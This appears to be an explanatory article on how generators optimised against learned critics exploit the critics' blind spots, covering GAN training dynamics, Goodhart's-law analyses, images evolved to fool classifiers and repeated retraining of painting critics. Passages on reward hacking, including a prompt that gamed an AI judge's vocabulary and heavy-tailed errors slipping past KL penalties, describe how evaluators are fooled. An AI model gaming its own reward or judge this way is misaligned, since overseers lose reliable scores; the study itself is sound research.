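# Generator–evaluator co-adaptation when a learned critic approves generated world content

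## Learned critics as approvers of generated worlds

Procedural content generation is the use of algorithms to produce game or simulation content, such as levels, maps, quests, characters, furnished rooms, and sometimes the rules of the game itself. Game developers have relied on it since *Rogue* (1980), which builds a new dungeon each time someone plays. Researchers who train robots and other artificial agents now generate simulated worlds too, because people can't build enough of them by hand. There are also too many to review by hand, so developers often use the score from a trained model, called a critic, to decide what stays in. If they also optimise the generator (the model or search process that makes the content) for that score, the generator can learn the critic's quirks instead of the intended criterion, which is what the designers wanted from the content.

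*MolmoSpaces* (Kim, Pumacay and colleagues, 2026) released more than 230,000 simulated indoor environments for robots. About 110,000 of them came from a pipeline in which a large language model turns a short text prompt into a scene (a cat cafe, a lounge, a museum) and an optimiser places the objects. A person who spent one minute on each of those scenes would need about 1,800 hours, roughly a working year. Human review in this field is much smaller in scale. *SceneSmith* (2026) tested another indoor-scene generator on 210 prompts and had people compare the resulting scenes side by side. *On the Evaluation of Procedural Level Generation Systems* (2024) surveyed 137 papers that introduced such systems and found evaluation with human players only 27 times.

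A physics simulator did much of the checking for MolmoSpaces. Kim and colleagues let each scene settle for about 20 simulated seconds, then tested whether objects stayed still, whether any overlapped, whether loose objects rose at least 5 cm under an upward force, and whether doors and drawers moved through at least 70% of their range. The language-model scenes had pass rates above 93% on the first three tests but about 65% on the last. The lower rate was mostly because of how the furniture was positioned. Such tests are ground-truth checks because they run the content and record what happens.

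Physics checks cannot determine whether a chair looks like a chair, so the team had GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, two general-purpose OpenAI models, annotate 625,000 object models from an internet collection for scale, missing geometry and texture quality. Filtering on these annotations and some technical criteria left 129,000 objects, and no human looked at most of the rejected ones.

Volume is one reason to have a learned critic approve generated content, and timing is another. *The Quest for Content* (2023), a survey of search-based generation, points out that developers can repair or regenerate poor content only if it is generated before release rather than as people play.

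### How the content gets made

The simplest method is to train a model on existing content and sample from it. Sampling is fast, but the model needs examples, which may be scarce. The original *Super Mario Bros.* has 32 levels, which *Increasing Generality in Machine Learning through Procedural Content Generation* (2019) counts as a few hundred screens of material.

Search can generate content without examples. A program proposes candidates, scores them, keeps the best and varies them, usually with an evolutionary algorithm. The same review describes a board-game generator by Browne and Maire in which a program played each candidate game and scored it on how often it ended in a draw, how early the winner became predictable and how often the lead changed. One of its games, *Yavalath*, went on sale. The drawback of search is the computation it requires, because it starts again whenever someone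 wants more content.

A third approach trains the generator itself to score highly. In *PCGRL* (Khalifa, Bontrager and colleagues, 2020), the generator is a reinforcement-learning agent that starts from a grid of random tiles, makes one small change at a time and receives a reward when the change brings the level closer to its goal. *PCGRL* describes this as searching the space of level designers instead of the space of levels. Training took 100 million frames per model, after which generating new levels took little computation. Where the score is differentiable, the generator can be trained more directly by following the score's gradient.

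Search and trained generators can be combined (one study trained a network on Mario screens and then searched its inputs for levels with many jumps), but both need a score to optimize. In *PCGRL*, the score came from hand-written rules, such as requiring exactly one player, one door and one key, with the key and door reachable in no fewer than 16 steps. Such rules are evaluators in the broad sense, but not critics. A critic is used when nobody can write the rule down, or when the direct check takes too long to run on every candidate.

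### Filter or training signal

In *The Procedural Content Generation Benchmark*, Khalifa, Gallotta and colleagues (2025) built a test suite that scores every item between 0 and 1 on each criterion. They note that the same score can serve as an error function for a learned model, a reward for reinforcement learning or a fitness function for search. This is convenient, but it also makes it very easy to reuse a critic for a new job without checking whether it is fit for that job.

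A critic that only filters discards some of the generator's output but leaves the generator unchanged, so the generator keeps producing the kinds of bad items the critic misses about as often as before. When the critic supplies the training signal, every high score makes the generator more likely to produce similar content.

Suppose one room in a million has a doorway too narrow for the robot, and the critic cannot detect it. This is a blind spot, a region of possible content that the critic approves and the intended criterion would reject. A filtered batch of 100,000 rooms will most likely contain no such room. But if the critic's score becomes the reward, and rooms with narrow doorways happen to score slightly higher than sound ones, training can push the generator toward them until most of its rooms have the flaw. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) draws the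 same contrast for language models. Picking the best of $n$ samples shifts the output distribution by an amount that grows at most with the logarithm of $n$, while weight updates can enable the model to produce outputs that were extremely unlikely before. A filter can still cause trouble if it keeps only the few top-scoring rooms from a very large batch, because selection that strict is already a kind of search for high scores.

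Some systems fall between checking a world once and training the generator against the critic. In *SAGE* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language-model agent assembles a 3D room with the help of two evaluators. A visual critic receives the object placements and five rendered views, and proposes objects to add or move. A physics evaluator loads the room into a simulator after every change and rejects placements that make objects collide or topple. The loop runs until the agent judges that the room meets the request. These repeated revisions give the agent more chances to exploit the visual critic's mistakes than a single pass would, but the loop does not retrain the generator, so an exploit that happens to work in one room does not carry over to the next.

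### The discriminator and the GAN objective

Critics differ mainly in their labels, and the labels fix what a high score can mean. The discriminator of a generative adversarial network (GAN) has the cheapest labels of all. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, set two networks against each other. The generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into a sample $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes a sample $x$ and outputs the probability that $x$ came from the training data and not from $G$. Both work on one quantity:

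$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The first term is high when the discriminator gives real examples a high probability, and the second is high when it gives generated ones a low probability. Updates to $D$ increase the sum, and updates to $G$ decrease it by making generated samples harder to tell from real ones. The original experiments alternated single updates to each network. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) calls this a game rather than an optimisation problem because each network's loss depends on the other's parameters, which it cannot change.

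For a fixed generator whose samples have distribution $p_g$, the best possible discriminator is

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

If the generator reproduces the data distribution exactly, the optimal discriminator outputs 1/2 for every item. Training is meant to end at this point, so a discriminator kept afterwards as an approver would give everything the same score. The proof that training gets there assumes that the networks have unlimited capacity and that the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step, and neither assumption holds in real training.

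The discriminator's training labels record where a sample came from. Nobody has marked any level as playable or unplayable, so the discriminator judges whether a level resembles the training data, not whether it works. The difference hardly matters for a picture of a face, where a smudged contour just looks a little off, but a Mario level with one impossibly long jump is useless however much it looks like Mario. *Increasing Generality in Machine Learning through Procedural Content Generation* calls levels, quests and puzzles "functional content" for this reason, and reports that GANs trained on them often produce things that look right but do not function. One likely cause is that GANs mostly learn local patterns, while whether a level works can depend on a key at one end and a door at the other, or on there being exactly one of each.

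A generator that matched the data distribution perfectly would make playable levels as often as the human designers did, so this part of the gap comes from limited networks and limited examples. Another part would remain even with a perfect match, because resemblance is the wrong target if the designers want levels that are hard for one particular agent or unlike anything in the existing game.

### Critics with other labels

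A surrogate is a model that predicts the result of a playtest without running it. *Deep Surrogate Assisted Generation of Environments* (2022) trains one on simulations of a fixed agent. From a picture of the environment, the surrogate first predicts how likely the agent is to visit each tile, then uses that map to predict the scores that guide the search. The search explores using these predictions, the agent plays selected candidates, and the results become new labels. Because the labels record what happens in the level, a surrogate is a much closer stand-in for "playable" than a discriminator is, but they record only what happens to one agent. *It might be balanced, but is it actually good?* (2024), a study of game-level balancing, cites earlier work by Karavolos and colleagues which concluded that artificial players do not replicate human behaviour exactly. If the level is for people,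 errors can therefore come from both the surrogate's predictions and the differences between the agent and human players.

A reinforcement learning agent usually has a critic that estimates how much reward the agent can expect from a given situation. The critic is trained on returns, the rewards that actually followed. In *Evaluation-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which does not concern generated worlds, the critic starts out random, learns from data collected in a warm-up phase, and then alternates updates with the agent. Each round first reduces the critic's squared prediction error over recent versions of the agent, then updates the agent. Automated curricula, which choose an agent's training levels by algorithm, use such estimates as a proxy for whether a generated level is useful practice at the agent's present ability. The critic's assessment of the same level changes as the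 agent improves.

A preference-trained model uses people's opinions as labels. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method for language models, in which people compare two outputs $a$ and $b$, and a score $r$ is fitted so that the probability of preferring $a$ is $1/(1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))})$. Models can also be trained on ratings. *DB-3DME* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collected human ratings from 1 to 3 on the geometry of 2,619 generated 3D objects and on their match to the prompt, and trained a model to predict them. Such a critic scores content by whether people would judge it good, based only on the input it receives. The *DB-3DME* model receives 24 rendered views, so a hole that appears in none of them cannot lower the score.

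Vision-language models, which take both images and text, need no task labels, because a developer can write a rubric and request a score. *Physicl Scenes* (2026), for example, used Qwen3.8-27B to rate 3D scenes for layout realism, asset fidelity and aesthetics. These scores again rest on human judgement, but indirectly, because the model's standard for a realistic layout comes from its general training and not from human ratings of these scenes. Wang and colleagues similarly point out that a system optimised against an AI judge of text inherits the judge's blind spots.

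### Weak, exploited, co-adapted

People tend to say that a critic "failed" in three quite different situations.

A learned critic may simply be weak. Of the general-purpose models that Jia and colleagues compared with human raters, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on geometry, but its ratings correlated with the human ones at only 0.37. It matched the human rating exactly about 44% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing on a three-point scale. Newer models may well do better. Jia and colleagues did not optimise a generator against the ratings, so these errors reflect only the model's mediocre accuracy. Without such optimisation, a weak critic approves bad rooms at a steady rate, and people can estimate that rate for the whole batch by inspecting a few hundred approved rooms.

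In critic exploitation, by contrast, the generator changes while the critic stays fixed, and the score rises without any gain on the intended criterion. Wahi reports a clear example from language models rather than world content. In a production system, a revised prompt raised the pass rate on one of a judge's measures from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, while the system's precision at identifying defects did not change. A critic can have a very low error rate before this happens, but that rate was measured on rooms from an earlier version of the generator, and further training of the generator can make the estimate useless.

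In co-adaptation, the generator and critic each change in response to the other, and their agreement stops indicating that the content meets the intended criterion. Wang and colleagues argue that such pairs often converge on shared blind spots instead of removing them, though their evidence concerns language models. Simultaneous training alone does not produce this problem. A GAN's generator and discriminator both learn, but the discriminator keeps receiving real examples from outside the loop. A critic retrained only on content that its earlier version approved receives no such examples.

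Telling these situations apart requires a ground-truth check, such as playtests, and saved versions of the models. If a critic's verdicts match playtests on 70% of levels from a generator that was never optimised against it, the critic is weak. If agreement starts at 95% and drops to 60% after the generator trains against an unchanged critic, the generator has learned to produce levels the critic misjudges. If both models have changed, either could have caused the drop. The designer then has to score the same set of levels with the old and new critics and compare both sets of scores with the same playtests.

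## Why optimising against a learned critic selects its mistakes

Suppose a critic's parameters stay fixed, and write the score it gives a level as

$$S = V + E$$

The critic gives each level a score $S = V + E$. $V$ is the level's true quality, meaning how well it meets the intended criterion. $E$ is the critic's error, which is positive when the critic overrates the level and negative when it underrates it. The designer sees only $S$. Keeping the levels with the highest $S$ favours high error as well as high quality, because a point of either raises the score by the same amount. So even if the critic's errors average zero over all levels, it will tend to overrate the levels that are kept.

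The effect is easy to calculate if $V$ and $E$ are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Their sum then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 standard normal draws is about 3.24 on average, so the best of 1,000 levels has an expected score of 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.58. Quality and error vary equally, so on average each supplies half of that score. The winner's expected quality is 2.29, and the other 2.29 is error. The same calculation for other batch sizes gives:

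| Levels in the batch | Expected score of the top scorer | Its expected quality | Expected quality of the best level in the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

As the batch grows, the critic overrates the winner by more, but the winner also gets better, so under these assumptions an imperfect critic is wasteful but still worth using. A less accurate critic wastes more. If the errors have three times the spread of true quality, only a tenth of the winning score is quality.

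The score becomes less informative near the top. Its correlation with quality is 0.71 over all levels in this example, but only about 0.24 among levels that score above 4.58, so the critic can tell good levels from bad ones but can hardly rank the highest-scoring ones. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that with normally distributed errors this correlation shrinks to zero as selection gets stricter, though extremely slowly. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls the normal case "benign" because quality keeps rising even as the correlation disappears.

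### Errors with heavier tails than quality

That result depends on how rare extreme errors are. Under a normal distribution, a score of 10 most likely comes from a quality near 5 and an error near 5, because those two values together are more probable than a single value of 10. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. If errors follow such a distribution and quality doesn't, a very high score most likely comes from one very large error.

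Suppose $V$ is still standard normal, but the probability that the error exceeds $x$ is $1/x^3$ for any $x$ above 1. (These errors average 1.5 instead of 0, but adding a constant to every score doesn't change the ranking.) In a batch of a million levels, about 1,000 have an error above 10, while the chance that any has a quality above 5 is roughly one in four. The top of the ranking therefore fills up with ordinary levels whose scores are far too high. The top-scoring level in a batch of 1,000 has an expected quality of about 0.4, which falls to about 0.04 in a batch of a million.

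Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove the general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the critic's error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected quality of the content that passes falls back to the average of the unselected content as the required score rises. The outcome is no worse than picking at random, but the content has been selected for the critic's errors rather than for its quality.

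El-Mhamdi and Hoang find the same rise and fall when quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law. They explain that when a power-law error exceeds a large threshold, the expected excess is proportional to that threshold. A poor level needs a larger error than a good one to reach the pass mark, so when it does pass, it tends to overshoot by more. The highest scores among the levels that pass therefore tend to go to the worst ones.

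The argument so far depends on the assumption that the size of the critic's error is unrelated to quality, which is hard to believe for a learned critic. A critic trained mostly on sensible levels has had the least guidance on broken ones, so it may well make its largest errors there. Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse a case where low quality goes with large, heavy-tailed errors. As selection on the critic's score gets stronger in that case, expected quality falls below average and approaches its minimum.

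Thin tails don't rule out harm either if quality and error are related. When both are normal, with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$, each extra point of score changes expected quality by

$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}$$

Majka and El-Mhamdi study the case where quality varies more than error ($a > b$), which makes the fraction always positive. But the fraction can be negative when the errors are large and the critic tends to overrate poor levels. With $a = 1$, $b = 4$ and $c = -1.5$, it is −0.25, so each extra point of score lowers quality by a quarter of a point.

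The evidence on which of these cases describes real critics comes from language models. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that one preference-trained reward model gave to 16,000 chatbot outputs and found them close to normal, which suggests thin-tailed errors. But they also cite experiments by Gao and colleagues in which optimising against small reward models eventually lowered true quality, which thin-tailed, independent errors cannot produce. Kwa and colleagues think dependence between error and quality explains the discrepancy. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and they mention that Gao's reward models may instead have had heavier tails.

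### Errors the generator can find again

The formula $S = V + E$ also applies when $E$ is random noise, such as the effect of a human reviewer's mood, but scoring again can correct for that noise. In the normal example, a second, independent scoring of the best of 1,000 levels would average about 2.29 instead of 4.58, and averaging 100 scorings of every level would cut the spread of the errors to a tenth. Scoring again doesn't help when a trained network gives the same level the same score, error included, as it usually does.

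The difference between random noise and a blind spot matters more once the generator trains on the score. A level that a noisy reviewer overrates by chance gets an ordinary score next time, and these errors cancel out over many updates. In a blind spot, the generator gets the same undeserved reward every time it produces the level. Similar levels often share part of the error, so the generator can start at the edge of a blind spot, where levels are only slightly overrated, and reach the middle by following small increases in score.

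Different networks can also share these errors. *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015) describes a test with two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Images evolved to fool the first could also fool the second, so several similar critics may not catch one another's mistakes.

### Features the critic never had to learn

Many blind spots come from features that the training examples gave the critic no reason to use. *Experiments in Computational Aesthetics*, by Machado, Romero and Manaris, illustrates this with a small example. They had trained a network to tell famous paintings from images generated by an evolutionary program. In the example, the network measures only two features of an image, $x$ and $y$. The paintings cluster around (4, 3) and the program's images around (6, 4), so the network can separate them with the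 rule "accept if $x \leq 5.5$". This rule ignores $y$, so it accepts an image at (0, 10), about 8.1 units from the centre of the paintings, while rejecting images only about 2.2 units away.

The rule classifies every training example correctly, and no example would have penalised the network for ignoring $y$. Using both features might not have helped, because a straight line halfway between the two clusters also puts (0, 10) on the paintings' side. The image belongs to a third kind of content that resembles neither cluster, but a two-way classifier has to assign it to one of its two classes.

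A graded score makes this worse, because classifiers often give higher confidence to items further from the boundary. The paintings, at $x = 4$, are only 1.5 units inside the boundary, while an image at $x = 0$ is 5.5 units inside it. A generator optimised for confidence can therefore raise its score by moving past the real paintings to ever lower $x$, and $y$ can drift to any value as it does so.

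The same numbers work for a platform game. Let $x$ be the number of enemies per screen and $y$ the width in tiles of the longest gap, and suppose the character can jump at most five tiles. The designers' levels have about four enemies and a longest gap of three tiles, while the rejected levels have about six enemies and a longest gap of four. The critic learns to accept levels with 5.5 enemies or fewer. A level with no enemies and a ten-tile gap gets an excellent score, but nobody can finish it. Training didn't require the critic to learn which gaps are too long, because the character could jump every gap in the training data.

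$E$ is small wherever the critic has training examples and very large at (0, 10), where $V$ is very low. Selection is harmful when error depends on quality in this way. Real critics use far more than two features (the painting critic that guided evolution used 41), so there are more directions that the training data may not cover.

### Why validation accuracy misleads

Designers normally check a critic on held-out levels, which it did not see in training. In the platform-game example, the critic would pass this test perfectly. Fresh levels from the same two sources would again have short gaps, and the enemy count would again distinguish one source from the other. No level in the test set would have a ten-tile gap, because nothing has produced one yet.

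Held-out accuracy is an average over the test set, so a blind spot lowers it only in proportion to how often the old generator produced that kind of content. Misjudging the one-in-a-million rooms with narrow doorways would lower the critic's measured accuracy by only 0.0001 percentage points, even with unlimited test data. If those rooms later make up half of the generator's output, the same critic is wrong on at least half of the content it evaluates.

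The painting critics show how quickly this can happen. On average they classified more than 98% of held-out images correctly, though duplicate images across the data sets inflated that figure somewhat. Evolution then produced 50 images per generation. By the fourth generation, the chosen critic had accepted an image as a painting, and by the tenth, the best image scored above 9 out of 10.

A high correlation between scores and true quality offers less protection than it seems to. El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough limit on how selective a designer can safely be when errors have heavy tails. At a correlation of 0.9, keeping less than about the top 49% of candidates can be counterproductive. At 0.99 the limit is about 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. These figures depend on a particular model and may not hold for every critic, but most designers would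 readily pick the top 1% using a critic that correlates with human judgement at 0.9.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also ran a simulation in which the error came from a wrong assumption instead of random draws. A simple recommendation algorithm chose content for a user whose tastes shifted toward whatever it had already shown. The measure used to select the algorithm underestimated how easily those tastes shifted. Across 100,000 settings of the algorithm, the measure and the true goal had a correlation of 0.8. The setting that did best on the measure scored 986 on the true goal, while the best available setting scored 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the example suggestive rather than compelling evidence, which is fair for a toy model with one adjustable number. It does show that a measure can correlate well with the true goal across all candidates and still select a very poor one.

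### Images evolved to fool classifiers

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) demonstrated the problem in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, using image classifiers trained on ImageNet (photographs of objects) or MNIST (handwritten digits). They used evolutionary algorithms and gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts the pixels in whatever direction raises the confidence, to search for images that the classifiers would label with high confidence. The search produced images that people could not recognise at all but that the classifiers labelled as familiar objects with 99.99% confidence, including white-noise static labelled as a lion. Because confidence cannot exceed 100%, these results also show that a critic can go badly wrong even when its score is bounded.

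In *Expression-Based Evolution of Faces*, Machado, Correia and Romero tried to evolve pictures of faces. Their generator drew greyscale images from mathematical formulas, and three off-the-shelf face detectors were used to score them. A detector normally answers only yes or no, which doesn't show which rejected images are closer to passing, so the researchers built a graded score from the detector's internal stages. An image scored higher for passing more stages and for passing by a wider margin. They ran evolution 30 times against each detector. All 90 runs found images that the detector accepted as faces, but the researchers judged that only 14 found any that resembled a face, a judgement they acknowledged was subjective.

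Both experiments are old, and their success rates don't show how often current models can be fooled. Later researchers have partly taken the problem into account. In *Crafting Generative Art through Genetic Improvement*, Fredericks, Bobeldyk and Moore (2024) evolved drawing programs with an "art" classifier as one of several objectives. They did not rely on it fully because such classifiers are easy to fool, and they concluded that it was best suited to filtering out noisy images. This is roughly what one would expect, because the classifier was trained to distinguish abstract art from randomly generated noise.

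A search for a critic's errors can also find very little. Kwa and colleagues ran an automated search for word fragments that would raise the score from the same language reward model. The best sequence it found scored 2.24, compared with 0.33 for the chatbot's ordinary output, and the chatbot would almost never have written it. They acknowledge that a single search method on one model cannot rule out larger errors elsewhere. Still, deliberately searching for errors tests the critic where held-out data cannot.

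### When true quality rises with the score

Optimising against a fixed critic can still improve quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the critic's errors are thin-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper bound, expected quality grows without limit as the required score rises. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when quality and error both follow power laws and quality has the heavier tail, so that exceptional quality is more common than exceptional error, the score becomes a better guide to quality as selection gets stricter. If a few generated levels are brilliant and the critic's mistakes are all modest, the highest-scoring levels will mostly be brilliant.

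Limiting the search also helps, because quality usually rises before it falls as selection gets stricter. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, the errors have a much heavier tail than quality but only 1/256 of its spread, and selection becomes harmful only beyond about the top one in four million. A designer who keeps the best of a few hundred levels would never reach that point, but training a generator for millions of steps could go well past it. The point is hard to locate because it depends on the tail of the error, which ordinary test data barely samples.

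A generator that can produce only realistic content is even safer. In the platform game, the critic's rule considers only enemies, but it works as long as every gap is jumpable. If the level editor limits gaps to five tiles, the generator cannot reach the blind spot at (0, 10).

Developers more often impose a softer limit. They penalise the generator according to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far its output distribution has moved from the original. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail completely when the critic's errors are heavy-tailed, because a generator can then reach an arbitrarily high average score with almost no divergence. The generator behaves normally nearly all the time but very occasionally produces an item that the critic enormously overrates. For example, an item overrated by one million points, produced once in 100,000 outputs, raises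 the average score by 10. Capping the critic's score closes this particular loophole, because a rare item can then add very little to the average. To gain much, the generator would have to exploit the critic often, which would increase the divergence and therefore the penalty.

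## What changes when the critic keeps learning

A fixed critic keeps its blind spots, so an obvious remedy is to retrain it on the content it wrongly approved. In the platform game, the critic judged levels only by their number of enemies, so it gave high scores to levels with no enemies and a ten-tile gap. The developers could add those levels to the critic's training data with the label "reject".

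The critic can fit the new data and still ignore gaps. The designers' levels have about four enemies, so accepting only levels with between 2.5 and 5.5 enemies classifies every example correctly. Machado and colleagues mention this as a possible next step in their two-feature example. The generator then puts four enemies back and keeps the ten-tile gap. Once the developers mark those levels as rejects too, enemy count no longer separates them from the designers' levels. After these two rounds of failure, the critic has to use gap width, which the original data did not require.

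The generator learns to produce levels that the critic wrongly approves, and the critic then learns to reject them. Further training pushes the generator toward other levels that the critic wrongly approves. Throughout, the designers' levels stay in the training data as fixed examples of what to accept.

Now suppose nobody checks the levels, and the developers use the critic's approval as the label. The levels with ten-tile gaps go into the training data as examples to accept. Retraining teaches the critic to accept such gaps, and the generator gets even higher scores for making them. This is joint drift, and it can start even if the critic initially makes no mistakes.

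Suppose a critic accepts gaps up to two tiles wider than the average in its "accept" examples. The designers' original examples average three tiles, so the limit is five, the farthest the character can jump. A separate reward for difficulty leads the generator to make the widest gaps the critic accepts, which are five tiles. The critic then retrains with equal weight on its old examples and the new levels, which raises the average to four and the limit to six. Each further round adds another tile, and after ten rounds the critic accepts 15-tile gaps. It has approved every level the generator made, so the approval rate doesn't reveal the change.

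If half of the "accept" examples in every round are the designers' original levels, the limit settles at 6.5 tiles after two rounds. The critic still approves six-tile gaps that nobody can clear. How far the limit drifts depends on how much weight these fixed examples get.

Todd and Werner met this problem in evolutionary music composition when they let critics evolve alongside the generator. They warned that without human influence on the critics "the system can rapidly evolve its own unconstrained aesthetics" (quoted in Machado et al.).

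### A two-variable model of the chase

Labelling the generator's output "reject" teaches the critic about its mistakes, but the chase may still never end. A model with one number for each side shows why. Let $\theta$ be the number of tiles by which the generator's gaps exceed the designers' three, and let the critic give each level a rejection score of $\psi\theta$. The designers' own levels have $\theta = 0$ and always score 0. The generator changes $\theta$ to lower its rejection score, and the critic changes $\psi$ to raise it. If both take a gradient step of size $h$ at the same moment, the updates are

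$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - h\psi, \qquad \psi \leftarrow \psi + h\theta$$

The solution is $\theta = \psi = 0$, where the generator matches the designers and the critic treats all gap widths alike. Suppose the gaps start one tile too wide ($\theta = 1$), with an indifferent critic ($\psi = 0$) and $h = 0.1$. The critic begins to mark down wide gaps, and the generator narrows them. After about 16 steps the gaps have the right width, but $\psi$ has reached about 1.08, so the next update makes them too narrow. The gaps keep shrinking until the critic has reversed its preference. By step 32 they are about 1.17 tiles too narrow, a larger error than at the start.

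The squared distance from the solution after one step is

$$(\theta - h\psi)^2 + (\psi + h\theta)^2 = (1 + h^2)(\theta^2 + \psi^2)$$

because the cross terms cancel. The distance therefore grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+h^2}$ per step. At $h = 0.1$ that is only half a percent, but after 100 steps the pair is about 1.64 times as far from the solution as when it started. Smaller steps slow the growth without reversing it.

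Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, analysed a GAN of this form, which they called the Dirac-GAN. Every real example is the number 0, the generator outputs a single number $\theta$, and the discriminator is a straight line with slope $\psi$. They proved that simultaneous updates increase the distance from the solution at every step, whatever the learning rate $h$ or starting point. Near the solution, each step multiplies the distance by $\sqrt{1 + h^2 f'(0)^2}$, where $f$ is the GAN loss. The original GAN loss has $f'(0) = 1/2$, so at $h = 0.1$ the distance there grows by about 13% over 100 steps. When the networks took turns updating, they circled the solution in stable cycles without getting closer.

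Nothing moves the critic back to a flat line. When the generator is exactly on target, $\theta = 0$ and the critic's update is zero, so the critic keeps its slope, which pushes the generator off target again.

A gradient penalty supplies the missing force by charging the critic for steepness. In the two-variable model, a penalty of $\gamma\psi^2/2$ changes the critic's update to

$$\psi \leftarrow (1 - h\gamma)\psi + h\theta$$

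With $\gamma = 1$ and the same start as before, the distance falls below 1% of its original value within 100 steps. Adding random noise to both the real and the generated examples also works with the original loss, because a steep critic then misclassifies many of the noisy examples with high confidence. However, on the Dirac-GAN, Wasserstein GANs, which use a different loss and limit how steep the critic can be, generally fail to converge if the critic gets a fixed number of updates per generator update.

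Mescheder and colleagues also proved that the gradient penalty works for more general GANs, but only if training starts close enough to the solution and the generator can reproduce the data exactly. In their experiments on all 1,000 ImageNet categories, training was stable with the penalty, but without it quickly led to mode collapse, where the output shrinks to a few near-identical images.

When a generator adapts to a critic that keeps learning, stabilising the training moves the generator's output towards the reference examples, so the output can't be better than those examples. Stabilising doesn't help against joint drift, where the examples labelled "accept" change too.

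### Eleven rounds against painting critics

Machado and colleagues retrained their painting critics in rounds as the generator evolved new images. Their reference set was 3,322 paintings by 14 artists, including Cézanne, Picasso and van Gogh. The first rejects were 3,500 images that their evolutionary program had generated at random. In each round, they trained 30 networks to tell the two sets apart and chose the most accurate one to guide evolution, which ran for 50 generations of 50 images. They then added all 2,500 evolved images to the rejects, whatever their scores, and began the next round of evolution from the same random images.

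Retraining closed old blind spots, but each new critic had others. Over 12 rounds of training, networks with the same design as the critic that guided evolution misclassified only 0.51% to 0.76% of held-out images on average. From the second round on, those images included some that the program had evolved against earlier critics. Yet in each of the 11 rounds of evolution, the best image in the final generation scored above 8.4 out of 10, when anything above 4.9 counted as a painting.

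The search did take longer in some rounds. It took until about the sixteenth generation to beat the eleventh critic, compared with the fourth for the first critic. But the rounds between show no steady trend. By the tenth generation, the best score was 1.64 in round 9 and 9.84 in round 10.

Machado and colleagues stopped when the networks became harder to train in round 12, and a comparison of six critic designs suggests why. Three designs measured only the whole image, using 41, 31 or 18 features, with each smaller set contained in the larger ones. The other three also took these measurements for five regions of the image. The critics that guided evolution had used the 41 whole-image features. Between the first and twelfth rounds, training error rose significantly for all three whole-image designs and for none of the others. The 18-feature design went from misclassifying 0.76% of its training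 images to 1.73%. Evolution had made the images harder to tell from paintings on the features it was optimising, and had barely affected the other features. A critic that measures features evolution isn't optimising therefore has a better chance of detecting this kind of exploitation.

Because of the duplicates in their data sets, the researchers also tested the critics from rounds 1 and 11 on three separate collections. This table gives the share of each that the critics classified as paintings:

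| Collection | Critic from round 1 | Critic from round 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 masterpieces by artists outside the training set | 99.68% | 96.88% |
| 947 paintings from a web image search | 96.41% | 90.92% |
| 278 images that people had evolved with the same program | 17.99% | 10.07% |

Machado and colleagues concluded that the later critic had become better at recognising generated images without getting much worse at recognising paintings. The figures could also mean that it had become stricter about everything, since it rejected about ten times as many masterpieces as the first critic (3.12% against 0.32%) and more than twice as many of the web paintings. Because people had chosen the 278 generated images, this test doesn't show how either critic handles images that a search has evolved to exploit it.

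The researchers considered high scores in every round a success because they wanted a program that changes its artistic style without human help, and each retraining forced the generator away from its earlier work. By round 11, it had settled on muted images in a few specific hues, unlike those of previous rounds. For a developer who wants playable levels, the same result would be a failure, because 11 critics in a row gave near-perfect scores to content they were supposed to reject.

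### Whether the chase ends

Machado and colleagues also argued that if the reference set is fixed, the generator must eventually converge on it, however erratically. The critic learns to reject each style the generator discovers, so in the end only images with the qualities of the paintings should be left. Their argument requires that the generator and the critic can both always cope with the growing difficulty.

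The two-variable model never converges, but it isn't a fair test of this argument because its critic responds only to the generator's current output, while the painting critics trained on every image so far. *Breaking the Mould*, by Correia, Machado and colleagues, describes a better test, a larger experiment by some of the same researchers. They used about 26,000 paintings, a critic with 120 features and 30 separate evolutionary runs per round. They added approved images to the rejects if the images differed enough from one another.

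In the first round, the critic approved 38,283 generated images, which the researchers judged to be clearly different from human paintings. After retraining, the number fell to 1,426. Retraining can therefore make exploitation much harder, although the first critic was an easy target because the only generated images in its training data were random ones. The decline then stalled, with the count moving between 191 and 1,105 over the next 11 rounds and ending at 842 in round 13, the last one reported. The researchers expected either side to take many more rounds to fail. They repeated the prediction of eventual convergence, but their counts after round 3 show no clear movement towards it.

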